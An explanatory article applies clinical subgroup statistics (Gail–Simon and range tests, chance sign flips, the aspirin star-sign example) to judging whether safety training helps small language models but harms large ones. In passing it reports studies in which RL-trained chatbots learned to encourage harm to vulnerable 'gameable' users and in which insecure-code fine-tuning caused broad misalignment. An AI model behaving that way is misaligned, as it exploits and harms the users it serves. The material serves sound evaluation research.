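# Testing whether a safety-training effect really changes sign between small and large models

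## What it means for a safety-training effect to reverse with model size

A safety-training effect reverses with model size when the same training makes language models of one size behave better and models of another size behave worse. Medical statisticians have long tested the same kind of claim, because a drug that helps one group of patients may harm another. Their tests for patient subgroups can, with some care, work for models of different sizes.

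Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text from a very large collection of documents. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but does not reliably refuse dangerous requests or admit ignorance. Safety training is further training to reduce unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping them commit crimes. Developers often start by fine-tuning the model (training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) on demonstrations of good answers. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises draft answers, and the developers fine-tune on the revised versions. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also lists some newer methods that teach the model a written safety specification, the reasons behind it, or both.

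Model size usually means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A 7B model has seven billion of them.

### Why researchers start with small models

Small models take little compute to train, so a researcher can try many ideas on them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods against ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The target models had roughly 2B to 7B parameters, and each method got about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. The agents produced 1,601 methods across all runs. The team then tested selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains held up.

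Gains found in small models do not always hold up in larger ones. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used models of 0.5B and 4B parameters, partly because each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. When they tried one of their best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, it improved the score by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspected their own implementation was the cause. A gain that disappears in the large model wastes effort, but it does not make that model worse.

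A change of sign is more serious than a change in the effect's size. The position paper *Position* (2025) argues that AI companies should release small versions of their models, on the premise that safety interventions found in small models "reliably transfer" to much larger ones. If the sign flips between those sizes, small-scale tests will lead developers to choose training that makes the deployed model worse, and running more of those tests will only make them more confident in the wrong choice. Developers might also discard a method that harms small models but would have helped large ones. False reports of reversals are also harmful, because they give developers a reason to drop a method that works.

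### The effect at a given size

Let $Y$ be the rate of some unwanted behaviour, in percent. The effect of an intervention at size $s$ is

$$\Delta(s) = E[Y \mid \text{with the intervention}, s] - E[Y \mid \text{without it}, s].$$

$E$ is the expected value, the average result if the whole training and testing procedure were repeated endlessly with fresh random choices. If an average of 30% of a 7B model's answers are deceptive without the training and 18% with it, the effect is −12 percentage points. A negative effect is a benefit and a positive effect is a harm. The two groups of models should differ only in the intervention, with the same base model, other training and test questions.

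Researchers can only estimate $\Delta(s)$, because they train a few models and ask them a limited number of questions. The standard error is the typical distance, due to chance alone, between such an estimate and the true value. For a difference between two independent averages, it is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If the average with safety training has a standard error of 2.4 points and the average without it has one of 3.2, the effect has a standard error of $\sqrt{2.4^2 + 3.2^2} = 4$. An estimate of −12 would then be consistent with true effects from about −20 to −4, taking two standard errors either way.

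Statisticians call it an interaction when the true effect differs between groups. The invented figures below show the main possibilities for two model sizes. The number before each arrow is the rate of unwanted behaviour without the intervention, and the number after it is the rate with the intervention.

| Pattern | 7B models | Effect at 7B | 70B models | Effect at 70B | Kind of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
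| Steady benefit | 30% → 18% | −12 | 45% → 33% | −12 | None |
| Fading benefit | 30% → 18% | −12 | 30% → 26% | −4 | Quantitative |
| Vanishing benefit | 30% → 18% | −12 | 30% → 30% | 0 | Absence/presence |
| Reversal | 30% → 18% | −12 | 20% → 26% | +6 | Qualitative, with a change of sign |

In a quantitative interaction, the effect changes in size but keeps its sign. The term "qualitative interaction" is used less consistently. White and Elbourne (2005), in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, apply it when an intervention is beneficial in one subgroup and "ineffective or harmful in another", which would also cover a benefit that vanishes. Hudson and Shojaie (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine*, distinguish positive/negative interactions, where the effect has opposite signs in the two groups, from absence/presence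 interactions, where it exists in one group and is exactly zero in the other. Only the positive/negative kind is a sign reversal. The distinction matters in practice because data can show that an effect is small but not that it is exactly zero, so, as Hudson and Shojaie demonstrate, the standard likelihood-ratio test can never support an absence/presence interaction.

Whether a quantitative interaction appears also depends on how the effect is measured. Suppose training halves the rate of bad behaviour at both sizes, from 40% to 20% in small models and from 10% to 5% in large ones. The effect shrinks from −20 to −5 percentage points, but the ratio is one half at both sizes. White and Elbourne give the example of a trial of ultrasound for infants with suspected hip dysplasia. There was strong evidence that the effect differed between the two subgroups when it was measured as a difference in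 risk (p < 0.001), but no clear evidence when it was measured as a ratio of risks (p = 0.14). White and Elbourne note that changing the measure can usually remove a quantitative interaction but cannot remove a qualitative one.

*EOPSA* (2026) seems to show something similar. It reports results for a safety-training method on two sizes of the Qwen3 model. The method raised the average safety score, where higher is better, from 79.58% to 99.16% for the 14B model and from 74.01% to 99.73% for the 32B model. The gain was about 6 points larger at 32B, nearly all because that model started lower and both finished close to the maximum.

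### Three claims about size

People who say that safety "gets worse with scale" may mean any of three things, which need different evidence: an unwanted behaviour is more common in larger models (a size trend), an intervention helps less in larger models (a fading effect), or an intervention helps at one size and harms at another (a sign reversal).

Measuring how a behavior changes with model size requires no safety intervention. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects published size trends and finds that some behaviors worsen with size while others improve. Several teams found larger models more sycophantic, for instance, but calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, improved with size. A trend can also reverse between generations of one product. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, with higher scores worse.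 In the 2.5 generation, the larger Pro model scored 1.94 and the smaller Flash model 1.71, whereas in the 3.0 generation Pro scored 1.46 and Flash 1.53. The size trend reversed, but the study did not compare models with and without a particular safety intervention, so these scores cannot show whether any intervention's effect changed sign.

Canale proposes measuring fading effects by the alignment burden, the effort a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. In a reanalysis of public data on small text classifiers, the computing power needed to hold an attacker's success rate under 10% grew as the 0.60 power of model size. A model ten times larger would then need about four times the computing power, but would still benefit from the training.

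In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) taught base models that misbehaviour belongs to a special context marked by an invented word, fine-tuned the models on harmful advice inside that context, and tested them outside it. At 120B, the best-known version of the method cut the rate of risky advice to 21%, from 49% in a control with the same prompts, an effect of −28 points. At 30B the method was not consistently effective. At 550B it reduced broader misbehaviour but did not notably reduce risky advice. The benefit does not simply fade with size, because it was clearest at 120B, the only size at which O'Brien and colleagues had tuned their settings. The result is not a sign reversal either, because failing to help 30B models is not the same as harming them.

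Researchers have claimed such reversals. Africa and Mani (2026) report in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that a family of fine-tuning methods mostly reduced one fault in models of 7B to 20B parameters but increased it at 70B. Canale cites an older result in which training on human feedback reduced capability in small models (an "alignment tax") but improved it in larger ones.

The claims are distinct because $\Delta(s)$ is the gap between the curves for models with and without the intervention, while a size trend is the slope of one curve. In the steady-benefit row of the table, the behaviour becomes much more common at 70B in both trained and untrained models, but the intervention's benefit stays the same. In the reversal row, the untrained models improve with size, so someone looking only at them would think the results were good.

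### A size trend that reverses between environments

These claims are easy to confuse when a paper's summary mentions safety training, model size and a reversal. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) started with 11 instruction-tuned models of 0.5B to 14B parameters. Instruction tuning turns a base model into a chat assistant and usually includes safety training. They then trained each model further by reinforcement learning. The model wrote several replies to a message, a second model scored how well each would please the user, and training made replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Half of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning they would reward a reply that encouraged something bad for them. The researchers trained every model in each of three environments, with three seeds (the numbers that fix a run's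 random choices) for each combination.

They measured the largest gap in harmful exploitation during training, meaning how much more the model encouraged harm with gameable users than with other users. They compared this gap with model size using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 (the gap always shrinks as model size increases) to +1 (it always grows).

The correlation was −0.84 in Therapy Talk, where the model plays a therapy chatbot and has notes describing the user's vulnerabilities. It was +0.81 in Action Advice, where a general chatbot has to infer vulnerability from the way the user writes, and +0.72 in Political QA, where the harmful behaviour is echoing the user's politics. The Action Advice correlation stays at 0.60 or above no matter which single model is left out, but the Political QA correlation can drop to 0.12.

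Eshuijs and colleagues also traced the source of the difference. Telling the Action Advice chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to break the positive correlation. When they also described the user's vulnerabilities explicitly and removed the telltale writing style, the correlations came close to those in Therapy Talk. This is decent evidence that the size trend depends on the environment, at least among these models.

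All 11 models in those correlations had been through instruction tuning, so the correlations show how behavior varies with size in tuned models but not in base models. Without that comparison, they are not evidence that the effect of safety training changes sign with size. The reinforcement learning doesn't provide the comparison either, because it was the source of the hazard and not a remedy for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap in Action Advice grows from 1 to 3 between the smallest and largest chat models, and that it would grow from 2 to 6 in base models of the same sizes. Safety training would then reduce the gap by 1 at the smallest size and by 3 at the largest, so it would help more in larger models even though larger chat models behave worse than smaller ones.

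Eshuijs and colleagues compared base and chat models at one size, 7B, in one environment, Therapy Talk. Both of the base models they tested developed large gaps, while chat models of that size showed little or no harmful exploitation. This suggests that safety training helps at 7B, although a chat model differs from its base model in more than safety training. Showing a reversal would require comparing pairs of base and chat models at several sizes in the same environment.

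### Significant at one size, not significant at the other

A p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the observed one if the intervention had no effect. By convention, a result with p below 0.05 is called statistically significant. A significant effect at 7B and no significant effect at 70B do not show that the training "works on small models but not on large ones", but researchers often read the results this way, even when they have made the right comparison at both sizes.

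If the estimated effect is −12 at 7B and −6 at 70B, each with a standard error of 4, the 7B result is significant (p = 0.003) and the 70B result is not (p = 0.13). Whether the effects differ has to be tested on the difference itself, which is 6 points with a standard error of $\sqrt{4^2 + 4^2} \approx 5.7$. That is about one standard error from zero (p = 0.29), so a gap this large would often appear even if the true effects were identical. The case for a reversal is weaker still, because the 70B estimate is also a benefit.

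The same problem arises when the two p-values are much further apart. The statistics blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a result with p = 0.005, which most people would call very strong, with one with p = 0.2, which most would ignore. The two estimates are only about 1.5 standard errors apart. When two experiments are equally precise, the standard error of their difference is 1.4 times that of each estimate, so the difference here is only about 1.1 standard errors from zero.

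Horgan (2021), in *p value variability and subgroup testing*, describes a study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If the study is split into two equal subgroups, each has roughly a 50% chance of detecting it. When the true effect is the same in both subgroups, exactly one will be significant 50% of the time. An experimenter with that much data at each of two model sizes would therefore report "works at one size only" half the time, even though the effect is the same at both.

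Comparing statistical significance is especially misleading across model sizes, because large models are expensive and tend to get fewer training runs. If the estimated effect were −8 at both sizes, with a standard error of 2.5 for the small models and 6 for the large, the small-model result would be highly significant and the large-model result would not, even though the estimates are identical.

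This mistake is common even in fields where researchers usually get far more statistical training than in machine learning. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that researchers asking whether a treatment affected males and females differently tested that difference only 29% of the time. Instead, they usually reported that the effect was statistically significant in one sex but not the other.

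More data does not fully solve this problem. Hudson and Shojaie show that declaring an effect present in one group and absent in the other when only one test is significant can be wrong almost every time, even in very large samples, if both effects are real and one is weak. At any sample size, some real effects are too small to detect.

Showing a sign reversal requires evidence of harm at one model size and evidence of benefit at the other. The Gail–Simon test, the most widely used procedure for this, has roughly the same requirement. An estimate of −6 with a standard error of 4 provides no evidence of harm. An estimate of +6 with the same standard error would point toward harm, but a true effect of zero, or a small benefit, could easily have produced it.

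## How often opposite signs appear by chance

An estimate can have the wrong sign by chance, and this is more likely to happen at least once in a study that covers several model sizes. The probability of seeing opposite signs is easy to work out for an intervention that does nothing at any size and for one that helps equally at every size. The true effect doesn't change sign in either case, so any opposite signs are false alarms.

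### When the intervention does nothing

Suppose the true effect is exactly zero at each of $K$ sizes, and researchers estimate it independently at each one. Every estimate is then as likely to be negative as positive. The probability that all $K$ are negative is $(1/2)^K$, and the probability that all are positive is the same, so

$$P(\text{mixed signs}) = 1 - 2 \times (1/2)^K = 1 - 2^{1-K}.$$

If an intervention has no effect, and the estimate at each model size is independently as likely to be positive as negative, the chance of seeing both signs is 50% for two sizes, 75% for three and 94% for five. Researchers who test a useless intervention at five sizes will therefore usually find that it seems to help some models and harm others.

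Opposite signs look more convincing when they form a tidy crossing, with benefit at every size up to some point and harm at every size beyond it, or the reverse. If the intervention did nothing, all $2^K$ sequences of signs across $K$ sizes would be equally likely. The switch can fall in any of $K-1$ places and go in either direction, so the probability of a tidy crossing is $2(K-1)/2^K$. This is 50% for two or three sizes, 25% for five and about 5% for eight. A tidy crossing would therefore be fairly surprising over eight sizes but not over three.

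Opposite signs at two sizes are weak evidence of a reversal. They would appear half the time if the training had no effect, so even if a true reversal always produced them, they would be only twice as likely under a reversal. The evidence is somewhat stronger if researchers predicted the direction in advance, such as a benefit in the small model and a harm in the large one, because that prediction would be right by chance 25% of the time.

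### When the benefit is the same at every size

A real benefit makes wrong signs rarer, but by less than one might expect. Suppose a study has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that its pooled estimate across all model sizes is significant. At the usual two-sided 5% level, that estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, the true effect must therefore be $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ pooled standard errors from zero.

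Now split the data equally between $K$ sizes. Each size has $1/K$ of the information, so its standard error is $\sqrt{K}$ times the pooled one, and the true effect is only $2.80/\sqrt{K}$ of these larger standard errors from zero. If $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, each size shows an apparent harm with probability $\Phi(-2.80/\sqrt{K})$, and

$$P(\text{at least one apparent harm}) = 1 - \left[\Phi(2.80/\sqrt{K})\right]^K.$$

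With four sizes, for example, the standard error at each size is twice the pooled one, so the true effect is 1.40 standard errors from zero. The chance of a wrong sign at any one size is 8.1%. The chance that all four signs are right is $0.919^4 = 0.71$, so the chance of at least one apparent harm is 29%.

| Number of sizes | Mixed signs, no effect | Wrong sign at a given size, uniform benefit, 80% power | At least one apparent harm, 80% power | At least one apparent harm, 90% power |
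|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2.4% | 5% | 2% |
| 3 | 75% | 5.3% | 15% | 9% |
| 4 | 88% | 8.1% | 29% | 19% |
| 5 | 94% | 10.5% | 43% | 32% |
| 8 | 99% | 16.1% | 75% | 66% |

With two model sizes, the chance of at least one apparent harm is 5% if both supply equal information, but large models usually supply less. If the small model supplies 80% of the information and the large one 20%, the chance rises to 11%. With a 90/10 split it is 19%, and the wrong sign is nearly always at the large model. A safety method that helps equally at both sizes will therefore sometimes appear to harm large models when the budget for testing them is small.

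Clinical statisticians have done similar calculations for trials run in several countries. *Regional differences in multinational clinical trials* (2010) considers a trial with 80% power and a true benefit that is the same in every region. It gives a probability of roughly 50% that at least one of five regions favours the control group, and over 85% for ten regions. The formula above gives 43% and 88%. With five regions, the smallest observed regional effect is typically about zero and the largest about double the true effect. Raising the power to 90% or more made little difference.

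*Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* (Tanniou, van der Tweel and colleagues, 2016) reports lower figures from Li, Chuang-Stein and Hoseyni (2007), who asked a narrower question. Under a uniform benefit, they found that the chance of at least one negative subgroup estimate (here meaning harmful) is about 12% with six subgroups and 27% with 15. These figures are much lower than the table's for two reasons. Li and colleagues counted only trials with a significant overall benefit, which excludes many trials whose estimates were low by chance. Their subgroups also overlapped, because they split the same patients into thirds by two variables, or by five, so each subgroup held a third of the patients rather than a sixth or a fifteenth. For one three-way split, the formula gives 15%, which falls to about 7% among trials with a significant overall result. Treating the splits as independent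 then gives about 13% for two and 30% for five, close to the published numbers.

The figures for non-overlapping sizes also fall if the overall benefit is significant, but a wrong sign is still not unusual. With five sizes, the figure falls from 43% to roughly a third.

An intervention that really helps at every size is much less likely to show a *significant* harm at one of them by chance. Li and colleagues put the chance below 1%, even with 15 subgroups, when the overall benefit is significant. But if the intervention does nothing, about 12% of studies with five sizes will show a significant harm at one or more of them, unless the researchers correct for the number of tests.

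### Aspirin and star signs

The best-known demonstration of a false reversal comes from a trial of treatments for suspected heart attack. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reported on 17,187 patients in 417 hospitals. About half received aspirin for a month, and the rest received placebo tablets. Within five weeks, 804 of the 8,587 aspirin patients (9.4%) had died of vascular causes, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 placebo patients (11.8%). Aspirin cut the odds of vascular death by 23%, an effect about 5.2 standard errors from zero.

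The researchers then divided the patients by astrological sign. Among those born under Gemini or Libra, aspirin appeared to increase the odds of death by 9%, with a standard error of 13. Among everyone else it reduced them by 28%, with a standard error of 5. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) reports 150 deaths with aspirin and 147 with placebo for Gemini and Libra, and 654 against 869 for the other ten signs. Peto explains that the analysts looked at the results for all 12 signs and then pooled the ones that looked unpromising. At the other extreme, aspirin seemed to halve mortality among Capricorns.

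This is not very surprising. If the true effect was as large as the estimate and each star sign had a twelfth of the patients, the effect within a star sign was only $5.2/\sqrt{12} = 1.5$ standard errors from zero. There was then about a 56% chance that at least one of the 12 estimates would be in the wrong direction, even though the overall benefit was beyond reasonable doubt.

Testing the difference directly does not help if the groups were chosen after seeing the results. The gap between Gemini or Libra and the other signs is about three standard errors (p ≈ 0.003), calculated from the published odds and standard errors. That would be strong evidence if someone had singled out Gemini and Libra in advance. Such findings are also unstable. In ISIS-1, an earlier heart trial, the drug atenolol seemed to work especially well for Leos when the analysts counted deaths on days 0–1, but only Scorpios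 had a significant benefit when they counted deaths through day 7, according to a table from the breast cancer trialists' group EBCTCG, *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*.

Doctors do act on results like these when the subgroup seems more plausible than one based on star signs. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 report that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women who had had a transient ischaemic attack (a brief, stroke-like episode). Only 179 of the trial's 585 patients were women. US regulators approved aspirin for this use only in men, and did not extend the approval to women until 1998.

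Tanniou and colleagues discuss a case that remains unresolved. MERIT-HF, a trial of the drug metoprolol in 3,991 patients with heart failure, stopped early because the drug was clearly saving lives. The death rate with the drug was 5% higher in the US patients but 45% lower in all other countries. The test for a difference between the US and the other countries gave p = 0.003, about the same as for the star signs, and here too the analysts made the comparison after seeing the results. Metoprolol's US label says it is not known whether the subgroup differences are real or due to chance.

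The ISIS-2 group argued that the best estimate of aspirin's effect for any star sign is the overall result for all patients. For biological subgroups, they thought the size of an effect might well vary but its direction would usually be the same, provided the trial had excluded patients for whom the treatment was clearly unsuitable. Model size is more like a biological subgroup than a star sign, because larger models learn differently from smaller ones and an intervention might therefore affect them differently. Someone with a good reason to expect a reversal should need less evidence to believe it than someone who finds one between star signs. But the chance of a wrong sign depends only on the true effects and the standard errors, so a plausible explanation does not reduce it.

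Peto thinks a subgroup result deserves somewhat more weight when researchers specify that one comparison in the protocol and predict its direction. ISIS-2 included a comparison of this kind for its other drug, the clot-dissolver streptokinase, which doctors expected to work better the sooner patients received it. Streptokinase reduced the odds of death by 35% in patients who entered the trial within 4 hours of the onset of pain, by 16% at 5 to 12 hours and by 21% at 13 to 24 hours. The earliest patients benefited most, and the effect had the same sign in all three groups.

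### One opposite sign among 13 models

A similar lone exception appears in work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it misbehave much more widely. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied 13 models from 4B to 671B parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure computer code and another on secure code, and had both complete 240 sentences, such as "To gain more influence over humans, I would". A separate model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The effect is the secure-code copy's score minus the insecure-code copy's score, so positive again means harm. Fine-tuning is the suspected cause of harm here rather than a safety measure, but chance affects the signs in the same way.

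The harm from learning to write insecure code grew with model size (r = 0.67, p = 0.012), reaching +3.74 points in the 671B model DeepSeek-V3.1. In GPT-OSS-20B the effect was −0.97, which, taken at face value, means the training made that model better behaved.

The −0.97 is an average of two seeds, which gave −1.46 (p = 0.151) and −0.48 (p = 0.653). These p-values imply a standard error of about 1.0 for each seed's estimate, roughly five times that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The average has a standard error of about 0.74, so it is 1.3 standard errors from zero. It is the most negative of the 13 estimates partly because it is one of the noisiest.

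The chance of seeing a negative estimate also grows with the number of models that could have produced one. Seven of the 12 open models, including GPT-OSS-20B, showed no significant harm on any seed. If the true effect were zero in all seven, the chance that at least one estimate would be negative is $1 - (1/2)^7$, or 99%. The chance that the lowest would be at least 1.3 standard errors below zero is about 50%. One opposite sign of this size is therefore roughly what we would expect if insecure code had no effect on these models.

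Besides GPT-OSS-20B, two other models are partial exceptions. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gave +0.33 on one seed and −0.37 on the other, for an average of −0.02, and the negative result was significant on its own (p = 0.038). Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave −0.28 and +0.28. Since the same model can change sign from one seed to the next, opposite signs in two models with a couple of runs each are weak evidence of a real difference between them.

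Even a real effect of −0.97 in GPT-OSS-20B would not show that the sign depends on size. Average effects were between 0 and +0.2 in the 4B and 8B models and positive in most of the larger models, so the sign does not switch at any particular size. GPT-OSS-20B might differ from the others in its training data or architecture, although GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family, had small positive effects on both seeds (+0.11 and +0.35).

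More runs could settle whether the effect in GPT-OSS-20B is real. If the true effect is −0.97, about nine pairs of runs at the same precision would give an 80% chance of a significant result, though more would be needed if the effect varies between runs. For now, the best additional evidence is a second experiment, in which Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 of the models on reckless medical advice. This significantly increased misalignment in every one, including GPT-OSS-20B. The two experiments are not equivalent, because medical advice is closer than code to what the sentences test, but the second gives no sign that harmful training improves this model.

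## Statistical tests for a change of sign

Opposite signs often appear by chance, so evidence of a reversal also requires estimates on both sides of zero that are large compared with their standard errors. The usual test for this, which Gail and Simon published in 1985 for groups of patients, works the same way for models of different sizes. It assumes that the estimates are independent and roughly normally distributed, with known standard errors.

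### The Gail–Simon test

Suppose researchers have estimated an effect at each of $K$ sizes. The null hypothesis is that there is no reversal, meaning that the true effects are all benefits or all harms:

$$H_0:\ \Delta_i \le 0 \text{ for every size } i, \quad \text{or} \quad \Delta_i \ge 0 \text{ for every size } i.$$

Zero is allowed on either side, so a benefit that vanishes in large models counts as no reversal. The test has four steps:

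1. Divide each estimate by its standard error and square the result.
2. Add up the squares for the harmful (positive) estimates to get $Q^+$, and the squares for the beneficial (negative) estimates to get $Q^-$.
3. Take the smaller of the two sums, $Q$. If all the estimates have the same sign, $Q$ is zero.
4. Reject the null hypothesis if $Q$ is above the critical value for $K$ sizes. At the 5% level this is 2.71 for two sizes, 4.23 for three, 5.43 for four and 6.50 for five.

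The smaller sum matters because the evidence for a reversal is only as strong as the evidence for its weaker side. Hudson and Shojaie also interpret $Q$ geometrically, as the squared distance, measured in standard errors, from the estimates to the nearest set of effects with no reversal. The smallest change that removes a reversal is to move every estimate on the weaker side to zero. When the estimates are normal, a shorter distance means a better fit, so this is a likelihood ratio test. It compares how well the data fit the best set of effects without a reversal with how well they fit when the effects can take any values.

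The p-value is a weighted sum of chi-squared tail probabilities, where $\chi^2_h$ is the sum of $h$ squared independent standard normal variables:

$$p = \sum_{h=1}^{K-1} \binom{K-1}{h} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{K-1} P(\chi^2_h > Q).$$

The weights come from the no-reversal case that is easiest to mistake for a reversal. In that case the intervention has an enormous benefit at one size and no effect at the other $K-1$. $Q^-$ is then certain to be large, so a false alarm depends only on $Q^+$. Each of the $K-1$ null estimates has a 50% chance of being positive, so the number that are positive, $h$, follows a binomial distribution. If $h$ of them are positive, the sum of their squares has a chi-squared distribution with $h$ degrees of freedom. For three sizes the formula becomes

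$$p = \tfrac{1}{2} P(\chi^2_1 > Q) + \tfrac{1}{4} P(\chi^2_2 > Q),$$

and at $Q = 4.23$ the two terms are 0.020 and 0.030, which add up to 0.05.

The calculation takes a few lines of code. *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon* (Held, 2024) provides an R function that needs only the estimates and their standard errors. SAS's *Gail-Simon Test for Qualitative Interactions* describes a version that starts from tables of individual outcomes. That version suits patients better than models, because many answers from one model are not independent tests of the training.

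### Two sizes

With only two sizes, each sum contains one estimate when the estimates have opposite signs. The test then finds a reversal if each estimate is at least 1.64 standard errors from zero (1.64 is about the square root of 2.71). This is the cutoff for an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level, so one such test must show benefit at one size and another must show harm at the other. The p-value for a reversal is the larger of the two one-sided p-values.

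Suppose the estimated effects are −12 points at 7B and +6 points at 70B, each with a standard error of 4. They are 3 and 1.5 standard errors from zero, so $Q = 1.5^2 = 2.25$ and p = 0.067. The effects differ by 18 points, with a standard error of 5.7, which is strong evidence of a difference (p = 0.001). The evidence that the training harms the 70B model is weaker and falls just short of the usual 0.05 threshold.

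The false-positive rate depends on the true effects. If both are zero, a false reversal requires one estimate above +1.64 standard errors and the other below −1.64. Each of these has a probability of 5%, and there are two ways round, so the rate is $2 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.5\%$. Now suppose the effect is still zero at one size but is $m$ standard errors from zero at the other. The null estimate must land beyond 1.64 on the opposite side from the other estimate, so

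$$P(\text{false reversal}) = 0.05 \times \left[\Phi(m - 1.64) + \Phi(-m - 1.64)\right].$$

This gives 1.3% when $m = 1$, 3.2% when $m = 2$ and 4.6% when $m = 3$, and approaches 5% as $m$ grows. The 5% limit therefore applies when the training helps strongly at one size and has no effect at the other. If the training helps by two standard errors at both sizes, the rate is about 0.02%.

The simple rule allows 5% false positives but produces only 0.5% when both effects are zero. Miller, Molinari and Stoye (2024) prove in *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters* that it is still the most powerful valid test if moving the estimates further from zero can never undo a finding of reversal, which is a reasonable requirement. They also construct a test without this property that has a false-positive rate of exactly 5% whenever either effect is zero. It divides the distances from zero into bins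 and finds a reversal whenever two estimates of opposite sign fall in the same bin. They do not recommend this test, which would count estimates of +0.05 and −0.05 standard errors as a reversal, but not +3 and −1.5.

Two tests need no correction when both have to succeed, because requiring a second success cannot make false reversals more common. Miller and colleagues could therefore halve the p-value in a study of mammography, from 0.043 to 0.0215. Some researchers use stricter rules than they need to, such as an approach in economics that corrects for the two tests by requiring each estimate to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

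Another approach is to resample the data many times and conclude that the sign changes if the two effects have the same sign in fewer than 5% of the resamples. This test is valid when the estimates are independent, though slightly weaker than the simple rule, but its false-positive rate can be anywhere between 0 and 100% when they are correlated.

### When the effects differ but the reversal test is not significant

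Suppose a team measures the effect of a safety-training method at three sizes and gets these (invented) results:

| Model size | Effect (points) | Standard error | Effect ÷ standard error | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | −6 | 2 | −3 | 9 |
| 7B | −2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 70B | +3 | 3 | +1 | 1 |

The numbers move steadily from benefit to harm, and it would be natural to report that the method "backfires at scale".

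A heterogeneity test checks whether the three effects could all be equal. The best estimate of a common effect is the average weighted by $1/\text{SE}^2$, which here is −2.7 points. The test adds up the squared distances of the estimates from this average, again in standard errors:

$$\frac{(-6+2.7)^2}{2^2} + \frac{(-2+2.7)^2}{2^2} + \frac{(3+2.7)^2}{3^2} \approx 6.45.$$

If the true effects were equal, this sum would have a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so p = 0.04. This is moderate evidence that the effect varies with size.

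For the Gail–Simon test, $Q^- = 9 + 1 = 10$ and $Q^+ = 1$. The smaller sum, $Q^+$, is well below the critical value of 4.23, and the p-value is $\tfrac12(0.317) + \tfrac14(0.607) = 0.31$, so there is very little evidence of a reversal.

The two results are consistent because the tests have different null hypotheses. The heterogeneity test compares the data with three equal effects, and a common effect of −2.7 fits badly at both 1B and 70B. The Gail–Simon test compares the data with every pattern that has no reversal, including true effects of −6, −2 and 0. Those effects match the 1B and 7B estimates exactly and differ from the 70B estimate by one standard error, which is an ordinary amount of noise. The team can say that the benefit probably shrinks as models get larger, but not that the method harms 70B models. With the same standard error, the 70B estimate would have to be at least +6.2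 for the Gail–Simon test to find a reversal. Neither test uses the order of the model sizes, but a fitted trend would.

Medical trials can also show that an effect differs between groups without giving good evidence that it changes sign. *Detecting Qualitative Interaction* (Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles, 2014) discusses a trial that cooled patients during surgery for a burst brain aneurysm. Among men, 69% of cooled patients had a good outcome, compared with 57% of the others. Among women, the figures were 64% and 66%. The test for any difference in the effect of cooling between the sexes gave p = 0.03, but the Gail–Simon test for a change of sign gave a p-value above 0.2 (about 0.35, calculated from the published counts). Cooling may well help men more than women, but a gap of two percentage points is very weak evidence that it harms women.

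However, a non-significant reversal test is not good evidence that the signs agree. Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996), in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, simulated a real reversal that the heterogeneity test detected 77% of the time and the Gail–Simon test only 4%. They worry that researchers will find a significant difference between groups, fail to find a reversal, and conclude that the difference is unimportant. In the invented data, a true harm of 3 points at 70B would fit the estimates, so a developer about to train a 70B model should want more runs before using the method.

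### Tests for one large harm

When there are three or more sizes, the Gail–Simon test pools the evidence on each side of zero, which helps when several sizes show moderate harm. With four sizes, two harmful estimates that are each 1.8 standard errors from zero give $Q^+ = 6.5$, which is above the critical value of 5.43. A single harmful estimate 2.2 standard errors from zero gives 4.8, which is below it.

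In *A comparison of the power of two tests for qualitative interactions*, Piantadosi and Gail (1993) proposed the range test, which uses only the most harmful and most beneficial estimates. It finds a reversal if the most harmful estimate is more than $C$ standard errors above zero and the most beneficial is more than $C$ standard errors below it. At the 5% level, $C$ satisfies $\Phi(C)^{K-1} = 0.95$, which gives 1.64 for two sizes, 1.95 for three and 2.12 for four. The single estimate of 2.2 now passes, but the pair at 1.8 does not. Piantadosi and Gail found that the range test has more power when a treatment harms only a few groups, and the Gail–Simon test has more when it harms several.

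That advice may not hold when some groups have much more data than others. Bayman and colleagues simulated trials in seven hospitals and found that the two tests performed about equally well when each hospital had the same number of patients, but the Gail–Simon test did better when the numbers differed. Studies of model size usually have unequal amounts of data per group too.

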